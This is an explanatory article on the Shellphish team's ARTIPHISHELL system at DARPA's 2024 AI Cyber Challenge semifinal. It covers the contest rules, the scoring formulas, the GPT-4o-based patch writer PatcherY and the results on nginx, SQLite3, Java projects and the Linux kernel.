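# Shellphish at the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, August 2024

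## What was the semifinal, and what did Shellphish enter?

On 11 August 2024 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, named Shellphish as one of seven teams that had qualified for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Each team won $2 million, and the final followed a year later. The teams had entered cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and fix vulnerabilities in other software without human intervention. Shellphish, a hacking team of academics and students, entered a system called ARTIPHISHELL. The other finalists were 42-b3yond-6ug, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits.

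AIxCC ran from 2023 to 2025 and focused on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers write much of this code, and hospitals, banks and public utilities depend on it. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate that a critical vulnerability took 205 days on average to fix. DARPA wanted to find out whether AI could do the work faster. The health research agency ARPA-H joined the contest and added to the prize money to help protect hospitals, pharmacies and medical devices.

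Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied the AI. DARPA promised teams credits for the companies' language models in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). For the semifinal, it barred models that teams had trained or tuned themselves, partly because it wanted to see how much the companies' general-purpose models could contribute. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, advised on the challenges.

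The prizes came to $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each before the semifinal, the seven semifinal winners shared $14 million, and DARPA kept $8.5 million for the top three teams in the final.

### From announcement to result

DARPA announced the contest on 9 August 2023, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas according to a retrospective by the blogger lkmidas (2025). DARPA first planned a qualifying round followed by a semifinal. In December 2023 it merged the two into one event, to be held at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024, and raised the number of winners from five to seven. Teams therefore had to get through only one round to reach the final, and they had from March to July 2024 to build their entries.

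On 11 March 2024 DARPA announced the seven small-business awards, including one to Shellphish Support Syndicate, the company behind the team. This first $1 million was for a written concept, which a panel of government experts had scored for feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and completeness. Four of the seven winners (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) qualified for the final. The other three finalists entered through the open track and did not receive this money.

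DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) gives the rest of the timetable. In the spring the organisers released practice challenges, including one built on the Linux kernel and one on the automation server Jenkins. From 30 May to 8 July teams could submit a trial version and learn whether it solved the practice challenges unaided. The portal closed on 15 July, and the organisers took a marked copy of each team's code. The results were announced in a DEF CON session that began at 12:30 p.m. on 11 August.

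The systems probably did their work during the convention, not between the 15 July deadline and its opening. The timing is uncertain because the contest took place largely in the cloud and the hall in Las Vegas was partly a show. The rules date the semifinal to 8–11 August. In a notice of 17 July 2024, DARPA described the testing as still to come and promised large screens that would follow the teams' progress. On 9 August 2024 Trail of Bits described the semifinal as "starting today". Theori recalls in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that its system, written before the team left for Las Vegas, was running while its people were playing DEF CON's own hacking contest. None of these accounts gives a start or stop time, so some of the processing may have happened earlier. Either way, the teams could not change their code after the deadline.

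Sources disagree on how many teams competed. DARPA wrote of "nearly 40" systems in both July and August. Trail of Bits gives 39 teams, as does Meng Xu, a professor on the 42-b3yond-6ug team, in the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo CS student and professor on international team winning $2 million* (2024). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest written with access to the organisers' data, counts 42. None of these sources explains the difference. One guess is that 42 teams took part at some stage and 39 delivered a system by the deadline, which would also fit DARPA's wording.

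### The team

Shellphish began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with the computer scientist Giovanni Vigna. It dates its founding to 2005, when it won DEF CON's "capture the flag" contest, where teams compete to break into prepared programs. In 2016 it came third in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest like the AI Cyber Challenge, and won $750,000 with a system called Mechanical Phish, as the team's Purdue members recount in Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024).

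Shellphish could reuse more of its experience from the 2016 contest than its software, because the two contests differed. In 2016 the systems attacked and defended compiled programs that the organisers had written for the contest. AIxCC gave entrants the source code of real projects, which could run to a gigabyte, and language models, which had played no part in the earlier contest. The Purdue computer scientist Antonio Bianchi traces many of the ideas behind ARTIPHISHELL to four other DARPA programmes, CHESS, HACCS, AMP and HARDEN.

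By 2024 the AIxCC team had 25 members from Arizona State University, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue, according to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024). Three Arizona State professors, Adam Doupé, Ruoyu "Fish" Wang and Yan Shoshitaishvili, organised the company that supported the team, with Doupé as chief executive. They developed ARTIPHISHELL with their colleague Tiffany Bao and doctoral students and researchers. Including the March award, the team had won $3 million from AIxCC by the end of the semifinal.

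### The terms, through one invented bug

Suppose a chat program receives messages of 256 bytes. The first byte gives the length of the sender's name, and the name itself follows.

```c
void read_name(unsigned char *msg) {
    char name[16];
    int len = msg[0];
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
    show(name, len);
}
```

The program sets aside 16 bytes for the name and then copies as many bytes as the sender announced. If the first byte is 200, the copy runs 184 bytes past the end and overwrites whatever is there. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of the machine.

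To test this function without starting the whole chat program, someone writes a *harness*, a small program that passes a file's contents to `read_name`. The AIxCC organisers supplied the harnesses, and a flaw counted only if a system could reach it through one of them.

An overflow does not always crash a program, so a tester also needs a *sanitizer*, a tool that monitors the program as it runs and reports any unsafe step. Here, the unsafe step is writing a seventeenth byte into a space for sixteen.

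*Fuzzing* means running the harness on large numbers of generated inputs, usually small variations on earlier ones, until the sanitizer reports something. A fuzzer would find the invented bug almost at once, because most values of the first byte are too large. Flaws in real software often appear only when an input meets a series of conditions, and random variation may never produce such an input.

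The file that begins with 200 is a *proof of vulnerability* because anyone can feed it to the harness and get the same report. AIxCC also asked for the name of the sanitizer that would report the error and for the *bug-inducing commit*, the recorded change to the source code that introduced the bug. If the chat program once checked the length and a later commit removed the check, that later commit is the bug-inducing commit.

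A *patch* is a change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. Here, adding the line `if (len > 16) return;` before the copy is enough. Deleting `read_name` would also stop the sanitizer from reporting an error, but the program would no longer show names. The organisers ran functional tests to catch such changes.

### ARTIPHISHELL in July 2024

DARPA required finalists to publish their systems as open source after the final. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* lists two releases of ARTIPHISHELL, one for the semifinal and one for the final. The most detailed published description, by Zhang and colleagues, covers the later version, so its figure of 53 components applies to the 2025 system.

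Written accounts from 2024 are short. *AIxCC Finalists*, published by ACTION, a research institute based at UC Santa Barbara, describes the system in one sentence, as combining academic and industrial techniques to find, understand and patch vulnerabilities. Two days after the result, the podcast CTF Radiooo released a half-hour interview, recorded at DEF CON, in which the team's co-captains, who go by clasm and honululu, discussed their approach. The show notes contain no technical detail.

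Shellphish's *PatcherY* (2025) is far more informative. It documents one component, the patch writer, which the team released separately. Its sample logs date from June and July 2024, the last weeks before the deadline, so it is good evidence for how ARTIPHISHELL wrote patches in the semifinal. It is weaker evidence for any particular setting, because the team may have changed details before publishing the documentation in September 2025. The documentation also includes the command by which ARTIPHISHELL normally started PatcherY, here in a test on the web server nginx. The command lists everything the patch writer received from the parts that ran before it. Together with the contest rules, which accepted a patch only after a system had proved the flaw, this list allows a fair reconstruction of the order in which the parts ran.

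ARTIPHISHELL started with a repository of source code and its commit history, a build script, and the harnesses. From these it compiled an index of the functions in the code and a second index of functions by commit. Ordinary program analysis can produce both without a language model. Only commits added after the repository's first large one were in scope, so the second index could have narrowed the search to the functions those commits touched. Shellphish does not state in the PatcherY documentation that ARTIPHISHELL used the index this way.

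Next the system had to make the program fail. Fuzzing very likely produced the failing inputs, because PatcherY received them from a folder named "crashing seeds", and "seed" is the usual word for an input from which a fuzzer works. The 2024 accounts do not name the fuzzers or make clear whether language models helped at this stage, for instance by writing inputs or picking out suspicious code. Purdue's announcement calls ARTIPHISHELL "LLM-based" and credits it with identifying flaws as well as patching them, but that wording is too general to settle the question.

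The system then had to diagnose the failing input. In the nginx test, PatcherY received the sanitizer's full report, the type of error (an overflow in memory that the program had reserved while running), the commit to which the system had traced the crash, and a file labelled "poi", presumably for "points of interest" in the code. The input, the sanitizer and the commit were also the three things a team had to submit to get credit for a discovery, so the same diagnosis could be used both to patch the bug and to claim credit for finding it.

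The next step is the first where the role of a language model is certain. PatcherY assembled a prompt and asked a model to write the repair. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the team could choose another with a setting. In a log from 11 June 2024, PatcherY works on a flaw in Linux kernel code that receives encryption keys over a network. Team Atlanta, another finalist, attributes the flaw to a missing size check, which led the kernel to write past the end of a block of memory. The flaw closely resembles the invented bug above. The model answered in about 17 seconds. Its patch compares the stated length of the key with the size of the message, and if the key is too long, it logs an error, releases the memory and exits the function.

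PatcherY checked the model's answer by turning it into a standard patch file and compiling the patched program, which in this case took another 17 seconds and succeeded. More checks followed, and Shellphish puts the whole run, including those checks, at about ten minutes. The nature of the later checks can only be inferred. PatcherY had the crashing inputs, so it could have rerun them on the patched program, and ASU News describes ARTIPHISHELL as retesting software after correcting it. PatcherY could also try again if an attempt failed, since the log labels this one as the first of ten runs. The log excerpt stops after compilation, so it doesn't prove that this patch was correct. The flaw was also publicly known, and a model trained on public code may have seen the official fix.

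When several of the model's patches for a flaw passed, a conventional program ranked them. It checked the folder of finished patches every few seconds, gave each a numerical score and wrote an ordered list, with a separate place for patches it had ruled out. The documentation does not explain how it calculated the scores. The choice of patch mattered because submitting a second one for the same flaw counted against a team's accuracy.

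## How were the systems tested and scored?

DARPA gave every system the same five software projects. The systems worked on them one at a time and sent their findings to a scoring server. Patches earned more points than discoveries, a wider range of flaws raised the total, and wrong answers lowered it. Most of the rules are in DARPA's scoring guide for the semifinal, whose third version, dated 19 April 2024, appears to be the last. Some practical details, such as the length of each run, come from instructions that DARPA placed in the teams' code repositories and that Theori later published with its system.

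### How the organisers built a challenge project

Each challenge project began as a widely used open-source program. The organisers discarded its commit history, stored the code as one large initial commit, and added a series of smaller commits that they had written, selected or reworked. Some of these commits contained only harmless code, while the others each introduced one seeded vulnerability. Only flaws introduced by the later commits counted, so systems could ignore old bugs in the original program.

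Even so, a system could not find the flaws just by reading the new lines. Theori points out that shortening a buffer or removing a length check can be safe or dangerous depending on the rest of the program, and the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code.

DARPA kept the number of flaws secret and did not release the harnesses before the contest. Only flaws in C and Java counted, and many of them involved memory corruption, as in the invented chat program. DARPA promised to base fewer than a third of the planted flaws on existing vulnerabilities and to invent the rest. A real flaw that the organisers had not planted earned the same points if it was introduced by one of the later commits.

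Each project came with scripts for building the program, running its tests and passing an input to a harness. The organisers modelled this layout on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Google (2024) helped design the challenges and built its own system for DARPA's practice challenge to try out the contest.

For C, the organisers based the sanitizers on established tools such as AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. Java prevents most of those errors by design, so its sanitizers must detect other kinds of misbehaviour, which are harder to define. Team Atlanta gives the example of Jenkins, which legitimately runs commands for its users, so an executed command could be an attack or normal use. The organisers chose the checks in Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java.

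### Machines, time and models

Each system had three machines, each with 64 virtual processor cores, 256 GB of memory and 2.4 TB of storage. It had no internet access except to the approved language models, which it reached through a relay. The organisers gave it four hours for each of the five projects, 20 hours in all, and cleared its working files between projects so it could not carry information from one to the next.

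Theori also reports a limit of $100 in model use per project. It calculated that processing the Linux kernel once with Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest available model, would have cost about $130. For large programs, a system therefore needed some other way to choose which code to show a model.

The approved models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. ARTIPHISHELL's patch writer used GPT-4o by default. Each system could send GPT-4o up to 400 requests and 300,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute. DARPA had promised to name the models by 1 May, but the list kept changing. The approved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 20 June, 25 days before teams had to submit their code.

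### One submission, step by step

Suppose the invented chat program is a challenge project, and a system has found the file that begins with 200. The system sends the scoring server the file, the commit that removed the length check, and the name of the sanitizer that should report the overflow. The server first checks the format, rejecting badly formed submissions without penalty and giving all others a receipt number.

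The organisers' sanitizers then tested the file on the latest version of the project. If the named sanitizer reported the error and the commit was correct, the system earned one discovery point and received a number identifying the vulnerability. If the file triggered no sanitizer, or a different one, the system earned nothing and the submission counted as inaccurate. A second file for the same flaw also counted as inaccurate. No commit contained more than one seeded flaw, so the server accepted only one discovery per commit.

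A system can find the right commit by *bisection*. It runs the failing input on the version halfway through the history, checks whether the program fails, and repeats this on the half where the behaviour changed. With 100 commits this takes about seven runs. Team Atlanta's system used a simple form of bisection. Bisection is slow on the Linux kernel because the system may have to rebuild and restart the kernel for each run.

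Once the server accepts a discovery, the system can submit a patch for it, citing the vulnerability's number. The server applies the patch and compiles the program. If either step fails, the server returns an error and counts the patch as inaccurate. If both succeed, it confirms only that the patched program compiles.

The organisers then run the patched program on functional tests, including hidden ones, and on inputs known to trigger the flaw. The patch earns one point if the program passes every functional test and no sanitizer reports an error, and nothing otherwise. The system does not receive the result.

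Without that feedback, a system had to judge its own patches. It could rerun the failing input and the project's public tests, but those checks could miss problems. One Team Atlanta patch stopped the crash and passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones. A second attempt at the same flaw reduced accuracy even if the first had failed.

DARPA withheld the results partly to allow for genuine, unplanned flaws. The organisers could not prepare hidden tests for flaws they did not know about, so they planned to judge patches for those flaws after the event. They tested each patch separately and did not measure whether it created a new vulnerability. But they threatened to disqualify teams for tricks such as switching off a sanitizer, or fixing a program that releases the same memory twice by removing every instruction that releases memory.

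### The formulas

The team score is the product of three quantities:

```
team score = DM × AM × f(V, P)
```

*V* is the number of accepted discoveries and *P* the number of successful patches, both counted across all projects. Every flaw counts equally, however hard it is to find or fix. *DM* is the diversity multiplier, *AM* is the accuracy multiplier, and *f* is the weighting function, which combines discoveries and patches:

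```
f(V, P) = α · log10(1 + V/α) + β · P
```

Each patch adds a constant β points to *f*. Because of the logarithm, a discovery adds at most about 0.43 points, whatever the value of the constant α, and additional discoveries add less. The smaller α is, the sooner their value falls.

The diversity multiplier depends on CWE classes, the public categories of software weakness:

```
DM = 1 + log10(1 + C_found)   / (2 · log10(1 + C_all))
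       + log10(1 + C_patched) / (2 · log10(1 + C_all))
```

Here *C_all* is the number of classes in the contest, *C_found* the number in which the system found at least one flaw, and *C_patched* the number in which it patched at least one. The multiplier is 1 for a system that finds nothing and 2 for a system that finds and patches a flaw in every class. The first few classes raise the multiplier most. In a contest with seven classes, finding a flaw in the first class adds 0.17, and finding one in the seventh adds 0.03. DARPA gave no separate bonus for handling both C and Java because it expected different languages to produce different classes of flaw.

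The accuracy multiplier falls as wrong answers accumulate:

```
AM = φ · σ((δ − s) / μ),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

*s* is the team's total number of inaccurate submissions, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constant δ sets the number of inaccurate submissions at which the curve falls most steeply, and μ sets how gradual the fall is. The constant φ scales the curve to give a team with no inaccurate submissions a multiplier of 1, so φ = 1 + e^(−δ/μ).

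DARPA planned to choose the constants before the contest. Version 3 of the guide does not give their values, and DARPA does not appear to have published them since. Without them, an outsider cannot calculate a team's exact score, even from a complete list of its discoveries, patches and errors.

If teams tied for a place in the final, the one with more scoring patches went through. The next tiebreakers were the number of genuine flaws found, then the number of invalid submissions, and finally speed.

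### A worked example

Take a contest with seven CWE classes. A system finds three flaws, each in a different class, and patches one. Its diversity multiplier is

```
DM = 1 + log10(4) / (2 · log10(8)) + log10(2) / (2 · log10(8))
   = 1 + 0.333 + 0.167
   = 1.5
```

With illustrative constants α = 10, β = 1, δ = 10 and μ = 3, the three discoveries contribute 1.14 to *f* and the patch contributes 1, for a total of 2.14. With no errors, the team score is 1.5 × 2.14 = 3.21.

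| Case | DM | AM | f | Team score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 found, 1 patched, no errors | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.14 | 3.21 |
| 3 found, 2 patched, no errors | 1.60 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 5.02 |
| 3 found, 2 patched, 5 errors | 1.60 | 0.87 | 3.14 | 4.37 |
| 3 found, 2 patched, 10 errors | 1.60 | 0.52 | 3.14 | 2.60 |
| 3 found, 2 patched, 15 errors | 1.60 | 0.16 | 3.14 | 0.83 |

A second patch, in a new class, raises the score by 1.81 points, of which 1.50 come from the patch itself and 0.31 from the greater diversity. If the system had instead found a fourth flaw in a new class but not patched it, its score would have risen only to 3.82.

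With these constants, five errors reduce the score by 13% and ten reduce it by nearly half. The penalty depends on the number of errors, not on their share of all submissions, so a system that makes ten errors has the same accuracy multiplier whether it also makes 50 correct submissions or two.

In the example, every flaw belongs to one class. Some flaws in the semifinal may have belonged to several, since DARPA linked each seeded flaw to "one or more" classes. DARPA also says that a team needed more than one vulnerability, in more than one class, to place in the top seven.

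### Objections to the draft rules

DARPA published draft rules in December 2023 and invited comments until 15 January. Trail of Bits raised objections in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*. DARPA revised the rules in March 2024, citing public feedback. It did not say which critics prompted which changes, so Trail of Bits' influence is uncertain.

Trail of Bits worried most that a system could do well in the contest by recalling known bugs, yet fail on new ones. The draft's sample challenge reintroduced a Linux kernel vulnerability disclosed in 2021, and commercial language models had almost certainly seen public descriptions of such flaws in training. Trail of Bits asked DARPA to exclude flaws disclosed before the models were trained. The March rules instead required that less than a third of the seeded flaws be based on existing vulnerabilities, which reduced the problem but did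 not remove it.

Teams that knew the projects in advance could also tailor their systems to them. Trail of Bits wanted at least 65% of the challenges to use undisclosed projects. DARPA confirmed ahead of time that Linux and Jenkins would appear, and Team Atlanta lists nginx as a third known project. By that count, only two of the five projects (40%), SQLite and Apache Tika, were undisclosed.

Another objection was that teams had to name the right sanitizer. One bug can fit several CWE classes, such as "out-of-bounds write" and the broader category of improper buffer operations. If the organisers had a separate sanitizer for each class, they might reject a correct discovery because the team had named a different one. The March rules kept the requirement but based the sanitizers on six existing tools, so teams could at least practise with similar ones.

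The request for the bug-inducing commit was new in March. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) had instead asked for the lines of code responsible for the flaw, and these would not have affected the score. A commit is easier to check automatically, because the organisers know which one introduced each seeded flaw.

Trail of Bits also wanted DARPA to test whether patches slowed a program down, since a correct patch can be useless if it makes the software too slow. DARPA did not add such a test, but it made the functional tests stricter. Under the draft, a patch would have kept half its value if it broke one feature and a fifth if it broke two. From March, any failed functional test reduced the patch's score to zero. DARPA also dropped a 5% bonus for patches that passed an automatic check of coding style.

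After the semifinal, Team Atlanta argued that requiring a failing input favoured fuzzing over language models, which may recognise suspicious code even when they cannot produce an input that triggers the flaw. It conceded that failing inputs gave the organisers a quick and objective check. It also asked for more time on large projects, because systems had the same four hours for Linux as for Tika, which is about a hundredth the size.

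### Proof before patch

Under the semifinal rules, a system could patch only flaws that it had itself proved. Zhang and colleagues, who include staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the contest's organisers, conclude that this disadvantaged systems that wrote good patches but had trouble finding flaws.

The scoring formula made the disadvantage worse. A system that missed a flaw lost both the discovery point and the chance to earn the larger reward for a patch. In the worked example, the system had found only three flaws, so it could earn points for at most three patches, even if it wrote patches perfectly. DARPA had foreseen part of this, noting in its draft that a system's discovery score would generally be at least as high as its repair score. In an example in the draft, a system that found every flaw but patched none would earn at most 16.6 of 50 points. The rules therefore favoured systems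 that could both find and patch flaws.

Theori found that the requirement also meant it always had a failing input for testing a patch, and it valued proofs because they spare human analysts false alarms.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), systems in the final no longer needed a proof to submit a patch. The organisers tested each patch against proofs from all the teams as well as their own, so a patch that blocked only one system's failing input could no longer pass if another team had found a different way to trigger the same flaw. A patch was worth up to six points and a proof up to two, and both lost value over time, down to half at the deadline.

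The final also treated errors more leniently. It replaced the count of errors with the share of submissions that were accurate, *r*, calculated separately for each challenge:

```
AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4
```

In the final, a system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Duplicate proofs no longer counted as errors, and neither did patches that compiled but failed the functional tests. Teams no longer had to name a bug-inducing commit, and they could use models they had trained themselves. The semifinal had given every system the same fixed machines, but Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that teams in the final could choose how to spend their computing budget.

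Separating patches from proofs changed less than it might have, because all seven finalists still built their patching around proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that three systems did patch flaws in shadowsocks, a networking program, without proving them. Those flaws repeated a single mistake in one large function, so a system that recognised the pattern could fix them together. No system triggered or patched four of the flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files.

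## What did Shellphish and the other teams find and fix?

ARTIPHISHELL was the only system in the semifinal to patch one particular vulnerability in the web server nginx. Purdue University reported this in September 2024, and it is the most specific result on record for Shellphish. Trail of Bits patched other nginx flaws, so Purdue's ambiguous wording can't mean that ARTIPHISHELL was the only system to patch nginx at all.

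A patch counted only if the system had first proved the flaw, so ARTIPHISHELL must have found this flaw as well as fixed it. Shellphish met the standard for finalists on the AIxCC results page, which means it found at least two flaws, in at least two CWE classes. Its totals may be much higher.

The same page has a chart of the finalists' results in eight classes, four for C and four for Java. For each class, a colour marks whether a team found a flaw, patched one or found nothing. The chart does not count flaws, so a team that patched five overflows has the same mark as a team that patched one. Neither Purdue nor ASU News describes Shellphish's row. For another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, team member lkmidas reports in *Two-year Recap* that the team found flaws in four of the eight classes and patched flaws in two.

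### The totals for all teams

Together, the teams found 22 of the 59 seeded vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). These figures come from the slides of DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, in the August 2025 talk *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. A flaw counts as found if at least one system found it, so the totals are for about 40 systems combined and are a poor measure of any one of them. If no other team patched the nginx flaw that Shellphish patched, the teams would have patched 14 without Shellphish.

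Finding flaws was harder for the teams than patching them. They found only 22 of the 59 seeded flaws, but patched 15 of those 22, or 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 25% as the share of *identified* flaws that teams patched in the semifinal, but 25% is the share of all seeded flaws.

Eleven of the 15 patches were for C programs and four were for Java programs. DARPA says teams did best in C, but its totals do not break down the 59 flaws by language, so the gap may partly reflect how many of the flaws were in C programs.

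Carney gives the average time to a patch as two hours but doesn't say when the timing began. If it began at the start of each project's four-hour run, the average patch arrived about halfway through.

Some systems scored nothing on a project because they failed before they could analyse it. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug's system did nothing on one or two of the five projects because of build errors the team had not tested for. A low total score can therefore reflect poor engineering as well as flaws that were hard to find.

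DARPA reported that the teams found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. The project without a patch was almost certainly the Linux kernel. In a message to the oss-security mailing list, the software security specialist David A. Wheeler (2024) wrote that, according to DARPA's chart of results by project, the teams found and fixed many flaws in nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but struggled with the kernel.

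### nginx

nginx delivers web pages and can also relay email. It is the best documented of the five projects, because the organisers released their modified copy soon after the semifinal. In late September 2024 it was still the only one they had released, according to Theori.

The release describes 14 seeded flaws, nearly a quarter of the total. Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, list them by class:

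| Kind of flaw | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Out-of-bounds write or heap overflow | 7 | The program writes outside the memory it set aside |
| Use after free | 3 | The program uses memory that it has already released |
| Null pointer dereference | 2 | The program follows an empty address and crashes |
| Double free | 1 | The program releases the same memory twice |
| Out-of-bounds read | 1 | The program reads outside the memory it set aside |

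Systems could reach 11 of the flaws through a harness that accepts web requests, two through a harness for reading email and one through a harness for sending it. Each harness takes input in a different format, so a system that could write only web requests would have missed the other three.

The organisers rated nine of the flaws for difficulty: three easy, two medium and four hard. One of the easy flaws involves requests for part of a file, such as the first 200 bytes. The contest's version of nginx accepts a non-standard option, `-r`, that makes it read those bytes in reverse order and can cause an overflow. Ordinary requests do not contain this option, so a fuzzer that starts from them may take a long time to produce it. A person or a language model reading the code is more likely to notice it. Triggering one of the hard flaws requires a web address that begins with `/old/` and is longer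 than 2,000 characters.

Ristea and Mavroudis used the 14 flaws to test language models on their own. For each flaw, they removed the others and gave the model the harness, the files containing the flaw and the name of the sanitizer. The model then had up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggered the flaw. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o triggered five and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet triggered six. Teams could use both models in the semifinal, where their systems had to work out where to look but could run fuzzers, which the models in this test could not. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a month after the semifinal, triggered 13.

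nginx probably accounts for seven to ten of the 15 patches. The upper limit follows from DARPA's totals: teams patched 11 flaws in C programs, and at least one of those was in SQLite3, the only other C program with patches. The lower limit depends on Trail of Bits, which reports that its system, Buttercup, was the first to patch six bugs. It lists this among its results in the nginx round, though it adds the word "overall", so some of the six may have been elsewhere. If all six were in nginx, Shellphish's patch makes a seventh.

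Purdue does not identify the flaw that only Shellphish patched. If the six flaws Buttercup patched were all in nginx, at most eight of the 14 remain as candidates. Other teams may have found the flaw but failed to repair it, so it was not necessarily hard to find. Shellphish had prepared for nginx by building a test for it into its patch writer.

### SQLite3 and the one real bug

SQLite3 is a small database engine that developers build into other programs. Team Atlanta says its system did relatively well on SQLite3. If seven to ten of the C patches were for nginx, one to four were for SQLite3.

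Team Atlanta's system also found a bug in SQLite3 that the organisers had not planted. One line in the database language SQL is enough to trigger it:

```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
```

The line creates a table for text searches. The `case_sensitive` option should be followed by a 1 or a 0, but SQLite did not check for one. When the value was missing, SQLite read one place past the end of its list of options, found an empty address and crashed.

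The system also wrote a patch. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that a good patch is harder to write than it looks, because the writer must understand that the options come in pairs. A patch that only checks for the empty address would prevent this crash but leave the faulty read in place.

A Team Atlanta member quoted by Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the team, said that the system worked without human intervention and that the team had not expected to target SQLite3. SQLite's developers have since fixed the bug. Finding it may have earned Team Atlanta no points, because the bug was already in SQLite's public code and not in the organisers' later commits.

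The organisers reported the crash to SQLite's developers on 6 August 2024 in a forum post, *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024). According to the post, the bug came to light "while running the AIxCC competition", but the semifinal officially ran from 8 to 11 August. At least one system had therefore worked on SQLite3 before DEF CON opened, either in a rehearsal or in the scored run. This is the best evidence that some of the processing happened in advance, although lkmidas remembers the systems running live for one day at DEF CON.

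Google Project Zero (2024) says that the discovery also inspired the team behind Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, to test the agent on SQLite. Big Sleep found a different, exploitable memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed in October 2024, on the day they received the report.

### Jenkins and Apache Tika

Jenkins and Apache Tika are the two Java programs. Jenkins automates software development tasks, such as building, testing and publishing a program after a programmer changes its code. Tika extracts text and other information from files in many formats.

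The AIxCC chart lists four classes of Java flaw:

- *Path traversal*: a file name such as `../../passwords` takes the program outside the folder it should stay in.
- *Command injection*: text from an attacker becomes part of a command that the computer runs.
- *Unsafe deserialization*: the program rebuilds stored objects from data that an attacker controls, which can cause it to run harmful code.
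- *Server-side request forgery*: an attacker makes the server send a request to an address of the attacker's choice.

These flaws are harder to distinguish from normal use than memory errors in C, and harder to prove. In C, an overflow often needs only a long enough input, but a Java flaw usually needs particular contents. Suppose a program checks whether a computer is online by running `ping` followed by a user-supplied name. The name `example.org; delete-files` could make it run a second command. A fuzzer that changes characters at random will mostly produce names that don't exist, and the program will return an ordinary error. The input has to contain a working command that passes every check before the program runs it. The sanitizer must then recognise that the command came from the input.

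The choice of sanitizers also determined which Java flaws were worth looking for. Team Atlanta first worked on web attacks against Jenkins, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser. It expected language models to be good at writing inputs for these attacks. When the organisers settled on Jazzer's sanitizers, the team shifted towards ordinary fuzzing with Jazzer.

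If the kernel was the only project without a patch, the four Java patches must include at least one for Jenkins and one for Tika. Team Atlanta's Java system had trouble with Tika. The team did not know why, but suspected the cause was that Tika opens files inside other files, such as a picture in a document in an archive. An input must be valid at every layer to reach the code that handles the innermost file.

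### The Linux kernel

According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Team Atlanta believed that no system had worked properly on the kernel, but it wrote that a week after the event, without the other teams' results. DARPA's statement that teams made discoveries in every project supports lkmidas. If lkmidas is right, Shellphish neither found nor patched a flaw in the kernel.

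One difficulty was the kernel's size. Theori estimated that reading it once would cost $130, more than the $100 budget. The estimate assumes a price of $0.25 per million tokens, which implies that the kernel is about 520 million tokens long. The leading model that could take in the most text at once had a limit of two million tokens, so it would have had to read the kernel in about 260 pieces, and it was not available in the contest. At the contest's limit of 300,000 tokens a minute for GPT-4o, reading the whole kernel would have taken about 29 hours, and each system had only four hours.

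A system could start from the later commits instead of reading everything, but it still had to find the related code elsewhere in the kernel.

Fuzzing was difficult too, as Google found when it tried DARPA's practice kernel challenge. The usual kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, generates sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Google considered it unsuitable because it explores the whole kernel, while the contest required inputs that worked through a particular harness. Google instead adapted AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary programs. It ran the kernel in a virtual machine and recorded which parts of the code each input reached. Google also had to work around the harness's failure to close files, which would soon have stopped the fuzzing.

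The practice flaw was still hard to find after hours of fuzzing unless Google supplied starting inputs close to the answer. Google blamed slow runs and the complicated input format. An input file for the practice harness begins with the number of commands it contains. Each command either sends a network packet or passes a message to the kernel, with its own size and settings fields. To trigger the flaw, the commands had to set up a little-used network protocol and then send an encryption key with a false length. Random changes to a file would usually break the format long before they produced that combination.

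Google suggested asking a language model to read the harness and write inputs in roughly the right format. 42-b3yond-6ug approached the same problem differently. Its system included Syzkaller, which Google had doubts about, and lkmidas's job was to analyse the kernel harnesses and work out the structure of their inputs. That work may explain the team's success, though lkmidas does not describe how the system found the flaw.

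Team Atlanta spent most of its engineering effort on the kernel, and its system eventually found and patched the practice flaw unaided. Shellphish's patch writer had also produced a patch for that flaw in June. Even so, according to lkmidas, neither team found anything in the kernel at the semifinal.

### Where did Shellphish rank?

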